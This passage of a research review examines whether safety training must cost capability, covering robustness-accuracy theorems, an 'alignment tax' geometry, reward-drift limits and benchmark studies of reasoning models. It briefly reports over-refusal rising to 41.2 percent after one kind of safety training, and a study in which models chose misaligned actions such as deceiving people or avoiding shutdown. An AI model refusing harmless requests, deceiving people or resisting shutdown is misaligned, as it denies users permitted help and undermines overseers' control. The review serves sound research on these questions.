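Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against such an attacker, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). If p is 0.95, robust accuracy can't exceed 19 percent for a classifier with 99 percent standard accuracy, or 76 percent for one with 96 percent standard accuracy.

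The 19 comes from counting cases. In 5 of every 100 examples, the strong feature is wrong. A classifier that makes only one mistake per 100 must follow the weak features in at least four of those five. In the other 95, the attacker reverses the weak features, which makes the examples look exactly like those five. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least four times in five and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. After the attack, every feature in the original five points to the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by making mistakes on ordinary examples, and it is allowed only one mistake per 100.

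On this task, no classifier can reach both 99 percent standard accuracy and 50 percent robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. But a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent on both. Switching to it from a classifier with 99 percent standard accuracy loses 4 points of standard accuracy and gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy. So proving that two ambitious targets exclude each other doesn't show how much a developer would have to give up to get most of both.

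Tsipras and colleagues were cautious about applying their result to real images. They acknowledged that their task assumes no classifier is both robust and very accurate, whereas many researchers believe that people are both. They countered that machines outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may depend on such features and become less accurate when trained not to use them.

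*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to how Tsipras and colleagues define an attack, arguing that the altered inputs aren't proper adversarial examples. In the case it discusses, the strong feature already points to the wrong label, and the attacker changes the other feature so that it does too. Someone who knew exactly how the task generates its data would then choose that label, but under Tsipras and colleagues' definition this is a mistake, because the original label still counts as correct. The paper accepts that other definitions may lead to different conclusions.

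### How far apart real images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images resemble the invented task. In four image collections, they measured how far each image was from the nearest image with a different label, using the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the distance.

| Collection | Usual attack size ε | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
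| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The smallest distances between images with different labels are 3 to 36 times the size of the usual attack. Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few bad examples from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, such as duplicate images with different labels. In SVHN, they removed three of 73,257 images.

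If images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand any change smaller than r by assigning each image to the category that contains the closest possible image. An image changed by less than r is still within r of its own category and, because the categories are at least 2r apart, more than r from every other, so the classifier gives the same answer as before. Yang and colleagues proved this for any number of categories, using a function that changes only gradually around each image.

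The invented task doesn't have this separation. Its bell curves extend forever and its strong feature is sometimes wrong, so examples with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. The theorem also requires an attack of at least 2η, which is large enough to move the centre of one label's bell curve to the other's. Yang and colleagues concluded from their measurements that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification.

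The proof by Tsipras and colleagues holds for the task they invented, but its premise fails for the images in these four collections. Anyone who claims to have a proof that safety and capability conflict should therefore be able to explain how to check its assumptions on a real system.

The reply has assumptions too. The classifier in the theorem is defined using every image that could belong to each category, whereas Yang and colleagues could measure only the images people had collected. Two possible images with different labels might be much closer together than any such pair in the collections. They accept this but argue that such pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test images. More importantly, a proof that a good classifier exists doesn't show how to train one.

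### What current methods can reach

Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training produced 93.8 percent standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, while adversarial training produced 83.5 percent standard accuracy and 43.5 percent robust accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier withstood attacks on about 93 percent of its training images, so its main weakness was that its robustness didn't carry over to new images.

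They then added dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. With one robust training method on SVHN, dropout raised standard accuracy from 92.4 to 95.2 percent and robust accuracy from 51.4 to 55.2 percent, so the earlier version was not on the Pareto frontier. On CIFAR-10, though, dropout made the same method more accurate but slightly less robust.

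Years of further work have reduced the gap without closing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models' standard accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has more categories than CIFAR-10. Under a weaker type of attack on CIFAR-10, the average gap was 3.5 points. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points.

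About half of these comparisons used an ordinary model of a related design because no score was available for one of the same design. When Bunzel excluded those comparisons, the average gaps were between 4 and 14 points. In each collection, the ten most robust models also scored well below the best ordinary model, so the gap isn't limited to poor defences.

This large failed search is good evidence that a developer who needs a robust image classifier today will lose some accuracy, but weaker evidence that the loss is unavoidable. The 186 attempts aren't independent, because researchers borrow designs and training methods from one another. Bunzel also found that papers on robustness rarely reported how much accuracy their models had lost compared with ordinary ones, so many researchers may not have been trying to close that gap. And dropout was already a standard technique when Yang and colleagues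 used it to improve both scores, which suggests that researchers had missed some fairly obvious options.

A bigger budget may not be enough. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, the best methods would need about 10³⁰ calculations to match people's robust accuracy. That would take 25,000 advanced AI chips about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates from existing methods far beyond anything researchers have run, and a new method could make it irrelevant.

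The same paper reports a small experiment in which people classified the attacked images and gave the original label only about 90 percent of the time. In roughly 10 percent of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that this label no longer fitted. A classifier could score 100 percent only by giving answers that people would consider wrong, so perfect robust accuracy, as the benchmark defines it, is a poor target. This result is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because an image can stop looking like a cat long before it comes close to any picture of a dog in the collection.

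In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied classifiers that can draw any boundary between two categories. They showed mathematically that, under certain conditions on the data, the distance between the most robust boundary and the most accurate one is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the size of the attack. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times ε. Small attacks therefore require only a small shift in the boundary. The number of extra mistakes this shift causes depends on how many images lie between the two boundaries.

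Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results about simple classifiers. Nakkiran, for example, proved that on one constructed problem, no linear classifier (one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results) can do well on both goals. He attributed this to the simplicity of the classifiers. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones. It doesn't contradict the result by Morris and colleagues, because they assume that the data vary continuously, while the strong feature in the invented task takes only two values.

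The guarantee also holds for finite data, but the number of examples required grows roughly as (1/ε) to the power Cd, where d is the number of values in each input and C is between 1.5 and 3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at the usual attack size the required number has thousands of digits. Fewer examples might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Textbooks now describe the conflict between robustness and accuracy more narrowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a theorem that "there are distributions where" a robust classifier must be less accurate. For ordinary photographs, theory suggests that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, but nobody has built one yet.

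### Safety and capability as directions

Researchers need another way to describe how safety and capability interact in language models, which have no equivalent of the distance between two photographs. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, treats them as directions inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a representation, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers had already found that moving the point in certain directions changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that a single direction largely accounts for whether a model refuses a request.

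Young assumes that one direction increases safety and another increases a given capability. Let α be the angle between them. Safety training moves the representation by up to a distance B, which stands for how much the developer lets training change the model. If the capability score changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The first term is the change in safety from moving along the capability direction. The second is the most safety the developer can gain by using the remaining distance to move at right angles to that direction, which leaves capability unchanged.

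Young defines the alignment tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability direction, which is the part of the safety direction that lies along the capability direction. With one capability, τ is cos² α, where α is the angle between the two directions. With several, the projection is onto the space that their directions span. If training must leave every capability unchanged, the largest possible gain in safety is B√(1 − τ), where B is the largest gain possible without that constraint. At a tax rate of 0.25, training can therefore achieve up to about 87 percent of B without any loss of capability.

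But squaring removes the sign, and the sign determines whether the goals conflict. The following figures come from putting two angles into Young's formula with B = 1.

| | α = 60° | α = 120° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Safety gain with capability unchanged | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Largest possible safety gain | 1 | 1 |
| Capability change at the largest safety gain | +0.5 | −0.5 |
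| Largest equal gain on both goals | 0.87 | 0.5 |

A developer who cared only about safety would also make the model more capable at 60 degrees, but less capable at 120 degrees. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Even at 120 degrees, a developer could improve both goals by 0.5.

Young misdescribes the extreme case. He writes that at a tax rate of 1, "any safety gain requires capability loss", and he calls the trade-off unavoidable when the angle α is zero. But at that angle his formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable trade-off is at 180 degrees, where the tax rate is also 1 but ΔS = −ΔC.

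Elsewhere in the paper, Young allows for a "negative tax", where improving a capability also improves safety, but his proposed test doesn't account for it. He suggests measuring each capability's tax rate before safety training and checking whether the capabilities with the highest rates lose the most. Yet by his formula, a capability at 60 degrees from the safety direction should improve. Researchers could distinguish expected gains from losses by reporting the cosine itself, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees and −0.5 at 120.

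Young also examines how model size affects the tax rate. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions of unrelated concepts have to overlap a little. If these directions are random, m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate in a model with d dimensions. Forty such capabilities would add about 0.01 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.0025 in one with 16,000. The amount added would not shrink if the number of capabilities grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

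The rest of the tax rate, which Young calls irreducible, comes from concepts that are related in the data themselves. He suggests persuasive writing as an example, because persuading readers takes the same understanding of them as manipulating them. He expects arithmetic and translation to belong to the part that shrinks. To find out which part a task belongs to, researchers would measure its tax rate in increasingly large models and see whether it levels off above zero.

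The irreducible part of the tax rate is also a sum of squares, so it would include even a permanent overlap that made a model safer as it became more capable. A rate that levelled off above zero would therefore show that safety and capability were related, but not that they conflicted.

This theory assumes that safety and capability change linearly, at least for small changes to the model. Larger changes could alter the safety and capability directions. The theory also describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the one request that gets past the safeguards. It takes the safety direction as given, but a direction that controls refusals may not correspond to what people mean by safety.

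Young ran no new experiments. He shows that his theory fits earlier results, including some from training methods that keep safety updates away from the directions used for other tasks. But he says these results aren't evidence for the theory, because other models would fit them too.

Within its assumptions, the formula can prove that two targets exclude each other. At 120 degrees and B = 1, a developer can gain at most 0.87 points of safety without losing capability, so it can't reach a gain of 1 point. It can if B rises to 1.16, so the proof applies only to a developer that keeps to the original limit on how much training may change the model.

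### A limit that developers can calculate

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026), calculates the effect of a similar limit without assuming anything about directions. The calculation starts with a model that hasn't yet had safety training and a program that gives each answer a reward. Developers commonly train such a model to earn high rewards while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when the original and trained models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

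Mathematicians already knew the ideal result of this kind of training. The ideal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. No model with the same drift has a higher average reward.

Suppose a model gives a safe answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half, with rewards of 1 and 0. If λ is 1, the safe answer's probability is multiplied by about 2.72 and the unsafe answer's by 1. After rescaling, the model answers safely 73 percent of the time, and its drift is about 0.11. Any training method that reached 80 percent would cause more drift.

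Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to calculate the limit before any training. They generated many answers from the original model, scored them, weighted each by e^(r/λ) and compared the weighted average reward with the ordinary average. The difference is the largest possible gain for that λ, and the same scores give an estimate of the drift. Repeating the calculation for different values of λ traces the whole Pareto frontier between reward and drift. About 1,000 answers per question were usually enough, but a weak penalty requires more because a few answers with very high rewards then dominate the average.

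They tested three methods against the limit. PPO and GRPO are common forms of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling does not change the model, but generates N answers to each request and returns the one with the highest reward. A model with about 7 billion weights had to respond safely to requests designed to elicit harmful answers, and a model with about 1 billion had to summarise Reddit posts.

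On both tasks, PPO and GRPO fell far short of the limit at every level of drift tested, even with the best of the many settings the researchers tried. Best-of-N came close to the limit throughout. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the methods, but someone who had tried only PPO and GRPO might have concluded that higher rewards required more drift. A calculated limit lets a developer tell whether a failed search has stopped short of what is possible.

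Best-of-N requires the developer to generate N answers for every one it uses, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried values of N up to 10,000. At large values, the conflict between reward and drift becomes one between reward and running costs, so the results show that the frontier is reachable but not that a company could afford to reach it. The experiments also used two fairly small models, so PPO and GRPO could fall short by a different amount in the largest ones.

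The limit applies to the reward that the scoring program assigns. When the program's scores differ from what people want, training can raise the reward while making the answers worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in the scores matter more as the penalty gets weaker, so the points on the frontier with the most drift are the least reliable. Averaging several scoring programs helps if their errors cancel out, but not if they all make the same mistake.

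Drift is also an imperfect measure of lost capability. A model that began every answer with a polite greeting would drift far from its original behaviour but still solve the same mathematics problems. Another model could drift very little on average and completely lose a rarely used skill. The calculated frontier therefore can't show how much capability a developer must give up to reach a given level of safety.

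## Measuring the capability cost of safety training

Because drift is a poor guide to lost capability, researchers usually measure the loss directly by testing a model on benchmarks before and after safety training. Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the score before safety training minus the score after. If a model scores 80 on a mathematics test before training and 74 after, the tax is 6 points.

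Subtracting a model's test score after safety training from its score before answers the practical question of how much worse the model became at that test. The difference is much weaker evidence about whether safety and capability conflict, because something other than safety may have caused the drop. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning ability and attributes the whole loss to safety training.

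### Faults in the usual measurement

A neural network trained on new material tends to get worse at what it learned earlier, whatever the new material is. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training a model on refusals may make it worse at mathematics for the same reason that training it on recipes would, but the before-and-after measure attributes the entire loss to safety.

Results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion weights, suggest that the error can be large. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the model on people's judgements of which answers were safe and another on judgements of which answers were helpful, both from the same dataset.

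| Test (percent) | Before | After training for safety | After training for helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.6 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests that succeed) | 7.5 | 5.7 | 57.3 |

By the usual measure, safety training lowered this model's GSM8K score by 12.9 points. But training for helpfulness lowered it by 15.5 points and made the model far less safe. The losses in mathematics and programming seem to come from this kind of training or from this dataset, regardless of whether the goal is safety or helpfulness. The safety version did clearly worse than the helpfulness version only on MMLU, by 2.7 points. Niu and colleagues included the helpfulness version as a rival method. It is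 a rough control at best, because its training evidently taught the model to help with harmful requests.

The measured capability loss also depends on the starting model. Sun and colleagues' formula starts with a pretrained model, but their experiments, like those of Niu and colleagues, start with models already trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. The experiments therefore measure the capability lost through additional safety training, which could be more or less per point of safety gained than the capability lost through the original training.

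The choice of benchmarks can hide a loss of capability. When Sun and colleagues gave a Llama model standard two-stage safety training, its MMLU score fell only from 71.1 to 69.0, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.3 to 43.3. Neither test is designed to detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless prompts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), one kind of safety training raised the over-refusal rate from 1.6 percent to 41.2 percent.

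Researchers also tend to assume that the capability loss from one safety method would occur with any method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) even says in its definition that training on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Yet Niu and colleagues compared two methods that both reduced successful HarmBench requests to 0.5 percent in a Qwen model. W-DOOR lowered the model's GSM8K score from 81.7 to 57.9, while their own method left it at 82.0. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

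### A better experiment

A control arm separates the effect of safety data from the effect of further training. Suppose a model scores 80. One copy receives safety training and drops to 70, while a control copy receives the same amount of training on ordinary data and drops to 76. The usual measure compares scores before and after safety training, which gives a drop of 10 points. But the control copy lost 4 points without any safety training, so the safety data account for only 6.

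The two arms should match in the number and length of examples, the training method and the size of each training step. Length is especially important for models that reason step by step, because short examples of any kind could teach them to stop thinking early. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which examines the reverse problem of reasoning training weakening safety, shows how hard matching can be. It includes a control model trained on other mathematics data, but that data also had a different format, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of response length or mathematical content.

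The subject of the ordinary data also matters. If the control model were trained on mathematics problems, it might get better at mathematics, which would make safety training appear to reduce capability more than it did. Training two control models, one on data similar to the benchmark and one on unrelated data, would show how much the choice of data affects the result.

Researchers should also compare several safety methods on the same data. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on refusals the model wrote itself, first compares methods using each one's original training set. These sets differ in size, so the paper also tests a rival method, SafePath, using ThinkSafe's prompts. The model retrained with SafePath still gave harmful answers 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for the model trained with ThinkSafe, so the amount of data didn't explain the gap.

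Repeated runs are necessary because training depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. Niu and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs. However, most of their deviations for GSM8K almost exactly equal the sampling error from testing once on the benchmark's 1,319 questions, so readers may learn little from them about how much training runs differ.

Finally, researchers can show the frontier between safety and capability by saving copies of the model throughout training, testing each for both, and plotting the results. One score before training and one after can't show this frontier. A method is better if its copies are more capable at the same level of safety, even if its final copy is the least capable of the set.

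### Early results

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. They reported that modest interventions to make large models helpful, honest and harmless did not compromise their performance.

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project reduced capability losses from training on human feedback by mixing in some of the original pretraining objective. This limits forgetting, but Sun and colleagues point out that it takes more computing power and that the developer has to choose the right mixture.

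In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, model averaging worked best. The developer averages each weight's value before training with its value after, which keeps part of the new behaviour and restores part of the old ability. In Sun and colleagues' later tests, averaging often undid some of the safety gains as well. After two-stage training, averaging raised a Llama model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 43.3 to 62.1 but lowered its score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 99.9 to 83.3.

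### A large loss in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding safety training after a model has learned to reason. Its main model, s1.1-32B, has about 32 billion weights and was built on an ordinary Qwen model.

The two safety training sets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain, each contain 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, and training made five passes through each set. In DirectRefusal, every refusal comes after the same short piece of reasoning, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning written by another model. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

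| Model (percent) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. Huang and colleagues concluded that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", at least when safety training follows reasoning training.

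These results don't establish that safety training must reduce capability. For each point of harm removed, accuracy fell by about 0.52 points with the DirectRefusal dataset but only about 0.24 with SafeChain. In another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain reduced GPQA accuracy from 49.5 to 41.4 percent while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Because LIMO32B became no safer, a gain in safety can't explain its loss of accuracy.

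A third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, though it still gave harmful answers to 42.1 percent of requests, down from 50.7 percent. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggested that training a model on data resembling its own writing might reduce its capability less.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* supports that explanation. Training a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal reduced its average accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. With the safety examples rewritten to fit the model, accuracy fell only to 48.7 percent, so about 30 of the 39 lost points came from how the examples were written. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on refusals it wrote itself, also preserved reasoning.

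Huang and colleagues had no control arm. A good control would have trained the model on harmless questions, paired with reasoning and answers as short as those in the DirectRefusal data. If that training had also lowered the score by 31 points, the model would have been losing its habit of thinking at length, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. The control would have taken little compute, since the DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight advanced AI chips.

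### Changing less of the model

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) kept the DirectRefusal data and changed the training method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that ordinary training altered far more of the model than refusals required. Refusals seem to depend on only a few directions inside a model, but ordinary safety training changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

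Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits those changes. A model stores its weights in large grids called matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. Correcting a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix then takes 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million, and every row of the correction is a multiple of A.

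Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared ordinary safety training with LoRA on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They ran ordinary training for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten, saving a copy of the model after each pass. They tested every copy on mathematics, science and programming, sampling eight answers to each question to reduce noise. LoRA made the models about as safe as ordinary training did while keeping their reasoning close to its original level.

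The 14-billion-weight model still became slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-weight model slightly worse at AIME problems, while the 7-billion-weight model improved across the tests. Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and capability, so allowing larger changes brought little benefit. The safety tests included direct harmful requests but not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

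The paper also explains mathematically when LoRA should work. In a simplified model with two tasks, ordinary training on the new task destroys the old ability. LoRA learns the new task and limits the error on the old one to roughly

C × (excess rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the old ability)

where C is the error of a model that always answers zero. The excess rank is how far the chosen rank exceeds what the new task needs, and the intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. With an excess of 1, the limit is less than 1 percent of C for an ability with a dimension of 118.5, but 83 percent for one with a dimension of 1.2.

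This theory assumes that the two tasks depend on entirely separate signals, so the tasks don't inherently conflict. Ordinary training creates a conflict anyway by changing weights that the new task doesn't need. The theory shows how a conflict can be only apparent, but it can't establish that safety and reasoning are separate.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA did not give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and therefore easier to damage. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in a Llama model without reasoning training. Two-stage safety training with LoRA reduced its IFEval score from 67.3 to 16.8, while ordinary training reduced it to 43.3.

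### Training around existing abilities

Null-space constrained policy optimisation, a method from Niu and colleagues, lets safety training change a model's weights in many directions as long as the changes don't affect a sample of general tasks. They run 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and programming examples through the model and record the inputs K that reach each weight matrix W. Before safety training, the matrix's outputs are WK. Training adds a change Δ to the matrix, so the outputs become WK + ΔK. If ΔK = 0, the outputs for the sampled tasks stay the same.

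For example, if a certain weight is always multiplied by zero on general tasks but not on harmful requests, training can teach the model to refuse those requests by changing only that weight.

Real inputs tend to use every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues keep the part of each safety update that lies in directions the sampled tasks hardly use, and remove the rest. Their proof that this preserves general ability is exact only for completely unused directions, and it covers only the sampled inputs, not abilities missing from the sample.

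They trained two models on about 11,000 safety examples, using reinforcement learning with rewards from a separate safety classifier.

| Test (percent) | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
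| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests that succeed) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |

Mathematics and programming scores show no consistent loss, although Llama dropped 3 points on AlpacaEval. If the errors before and after safety training are independent, the GSM8K scores are too noisy to rule out a true loss of about 2 points in either model.

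Niu and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, ordinary training produced strong safety but damaged general ability. With the penalty, ordinary training preserved ability but lost much of the safety. Someone who only adjusted the penalty would have seen a clear trade-off, but the new method did well on both. On the Qwen model, each training step took 102 seconds with the new method, compared with 129 for ordinary training with the penalty, and used about 5 percent more memory.

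Varying the method's settings brought back a trade-off. Protecting more directions preserved more general ability but made the model less safe. Sampling a larger number of general examples had the same effect, because it left fewer directions free for safety training.

Sun and colleagues' projection method, by contrast, protects the directions in which a small change to the weights would affect selected tasks. After two-stage training, it raised a Qwen model's IFEval score from 51.9 to 64.0, almost its original 64.3. But the model's MMLU score ended at 70.6, lower than the 72.1 after standard safety training. The Llama model's IFEval score recovered only to 57.7, about 10 points below its original score. Its safety score on WildChat prompts also fell from 59.4 to 45.8, so part of the recovery may have come from weaker safety training.

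The protection also depends on which tasks the developer selects. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness in the Qwen model during one kind of safety training, it scored 1.9 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Protecting only truthfulness raised this to 3.2 percent, close to the original 3.3, but reduced the IFEval score from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. Protecting both gave 3.4 percent on SimpleQA and 63.4 percent on IFEval. Their main comparison includes no mathematics or programming, so it provides little evidence about the abilities that Huang and colleagues found most damaged.

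Training with the method took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training. Mixing in general data, which InstructGPT did in a different form, took 4 hours 5 minutes and usually left the model less safe.

### Starting during pretraining

All these methods are meant to limit the damage from safety training that comes late. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text from which a model first learns. They added millions of documents written by other models, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses the safe action. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

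The researchers then asked models with 6.9 billion weights to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time. On questions without matching generated documents, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. The difference persisted after both models received the same later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rates were 34 and 9 percent.

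This experiment has a better baseline than the earlier ones because the ordinary model received almost the same training without the added documents. The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 percent when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47 percent when they appeared only near the end.

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but some benchmarks fell by more than the average. When the documents appeared throughout training, scores fell from 85 to 74 percent on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66 to 55 percent on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. PIQA's questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The GSM8K score fell from 35 to 30 percent, but it was 36 or 37 percent when the documents were added late in training. The evaluation did not include a programming benchmark.

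Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so some of these differences may be chance. They also suggest that adding any new text could lower the scores, because other researchers had tuned the original text for several of the same benchmarks. They had trained a useful control for this, a model with an equal amount of added text about misaligned AI systems, but left it out of their main capability comparison.

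### When changing one value shifts others

Safety training can also change a model's other values, which a capability benchmark would miss. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) studies ten broad values from psychology, including security, power and hedonism. Each of its 29,568 examples describes a situation and an action that supports or violates a value. A model rates the action on a five-point scale before and after an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one value.

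Chen and Shen then check which ratings change together. If a model comes to favour security more strongly in the same situations where it comes to favour conformity, the changes in the two values are correlated. The overall tax combines the correlations between all ten values, so it is higher when the values change together more.

Similar changes in the target value could produce different taxes. In one test, example prompts meant to weaken the value of power changed it by 0.11 in a DeepSeek model and 0.12 in GPT-4o-mini. The tax was 0.09 (standard deviation 0.01) for the DeepSeek model and 0.14 (standard deviation 0.02) for GPT-4o-mini.

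The formula behind these numbers, as printed, can't give a tax below 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself. Chen and Shen presumably left those self-correlations out. If so, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04. More fundamentally, they count any linked change as a tax, even a beneficial one.

Their measure therefore can't be added to a drop in mathematics or programming scores, but the concern is sound. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, two-stage training raised a Llama model's safety score on StrongREJECT from 56.6 to 99.9 percent but lowered its score on a test of stereotypes from 89.9 to 72.6. Capability benchmarks wouldn't have shown this decline, because it affected another safety goal. With the projection method, the model scored 88.1 on the stereotype test and 94.5 on StrongREJECT, so most of this conflict, too, came from the training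 method.

### How much of the conflict remains

Most of the 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured probably reflected an apparent conflict rather than a real one. In similar models, rewording the examples and changing the number of directions that training could alter each removed much of the loss. Neither change required a lower standard of refusal. The evidence is strongest for mathematics, because several of the studies tested it, and weaker for programming.

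The later studies don't show the same loss shrinking from 31 points to zero, because they tested different models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used smaller reasoning models than Huang and colleagues did. Niu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used models without special reasoning training, which had less reasoning ability to lose, and Tice and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Nobody in this group ran all the methods on one model alongside a control that received ordinary data, so the results can't be combined into a single estimate of how much the tax has fallen.

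A smaller real conflict may remain even with the best current methods. The best evidence is the trade-off in Niu and colleagues' settings, where protecting each extra direction left one fewer for safety training to use. The remaining losses are mostly a few points or less, and they affect different tests in different models, as chance would also produce. None of these studies specified in advance how large a loss would matter, so they can't establish that any method avoids a meaningful loss of capability.

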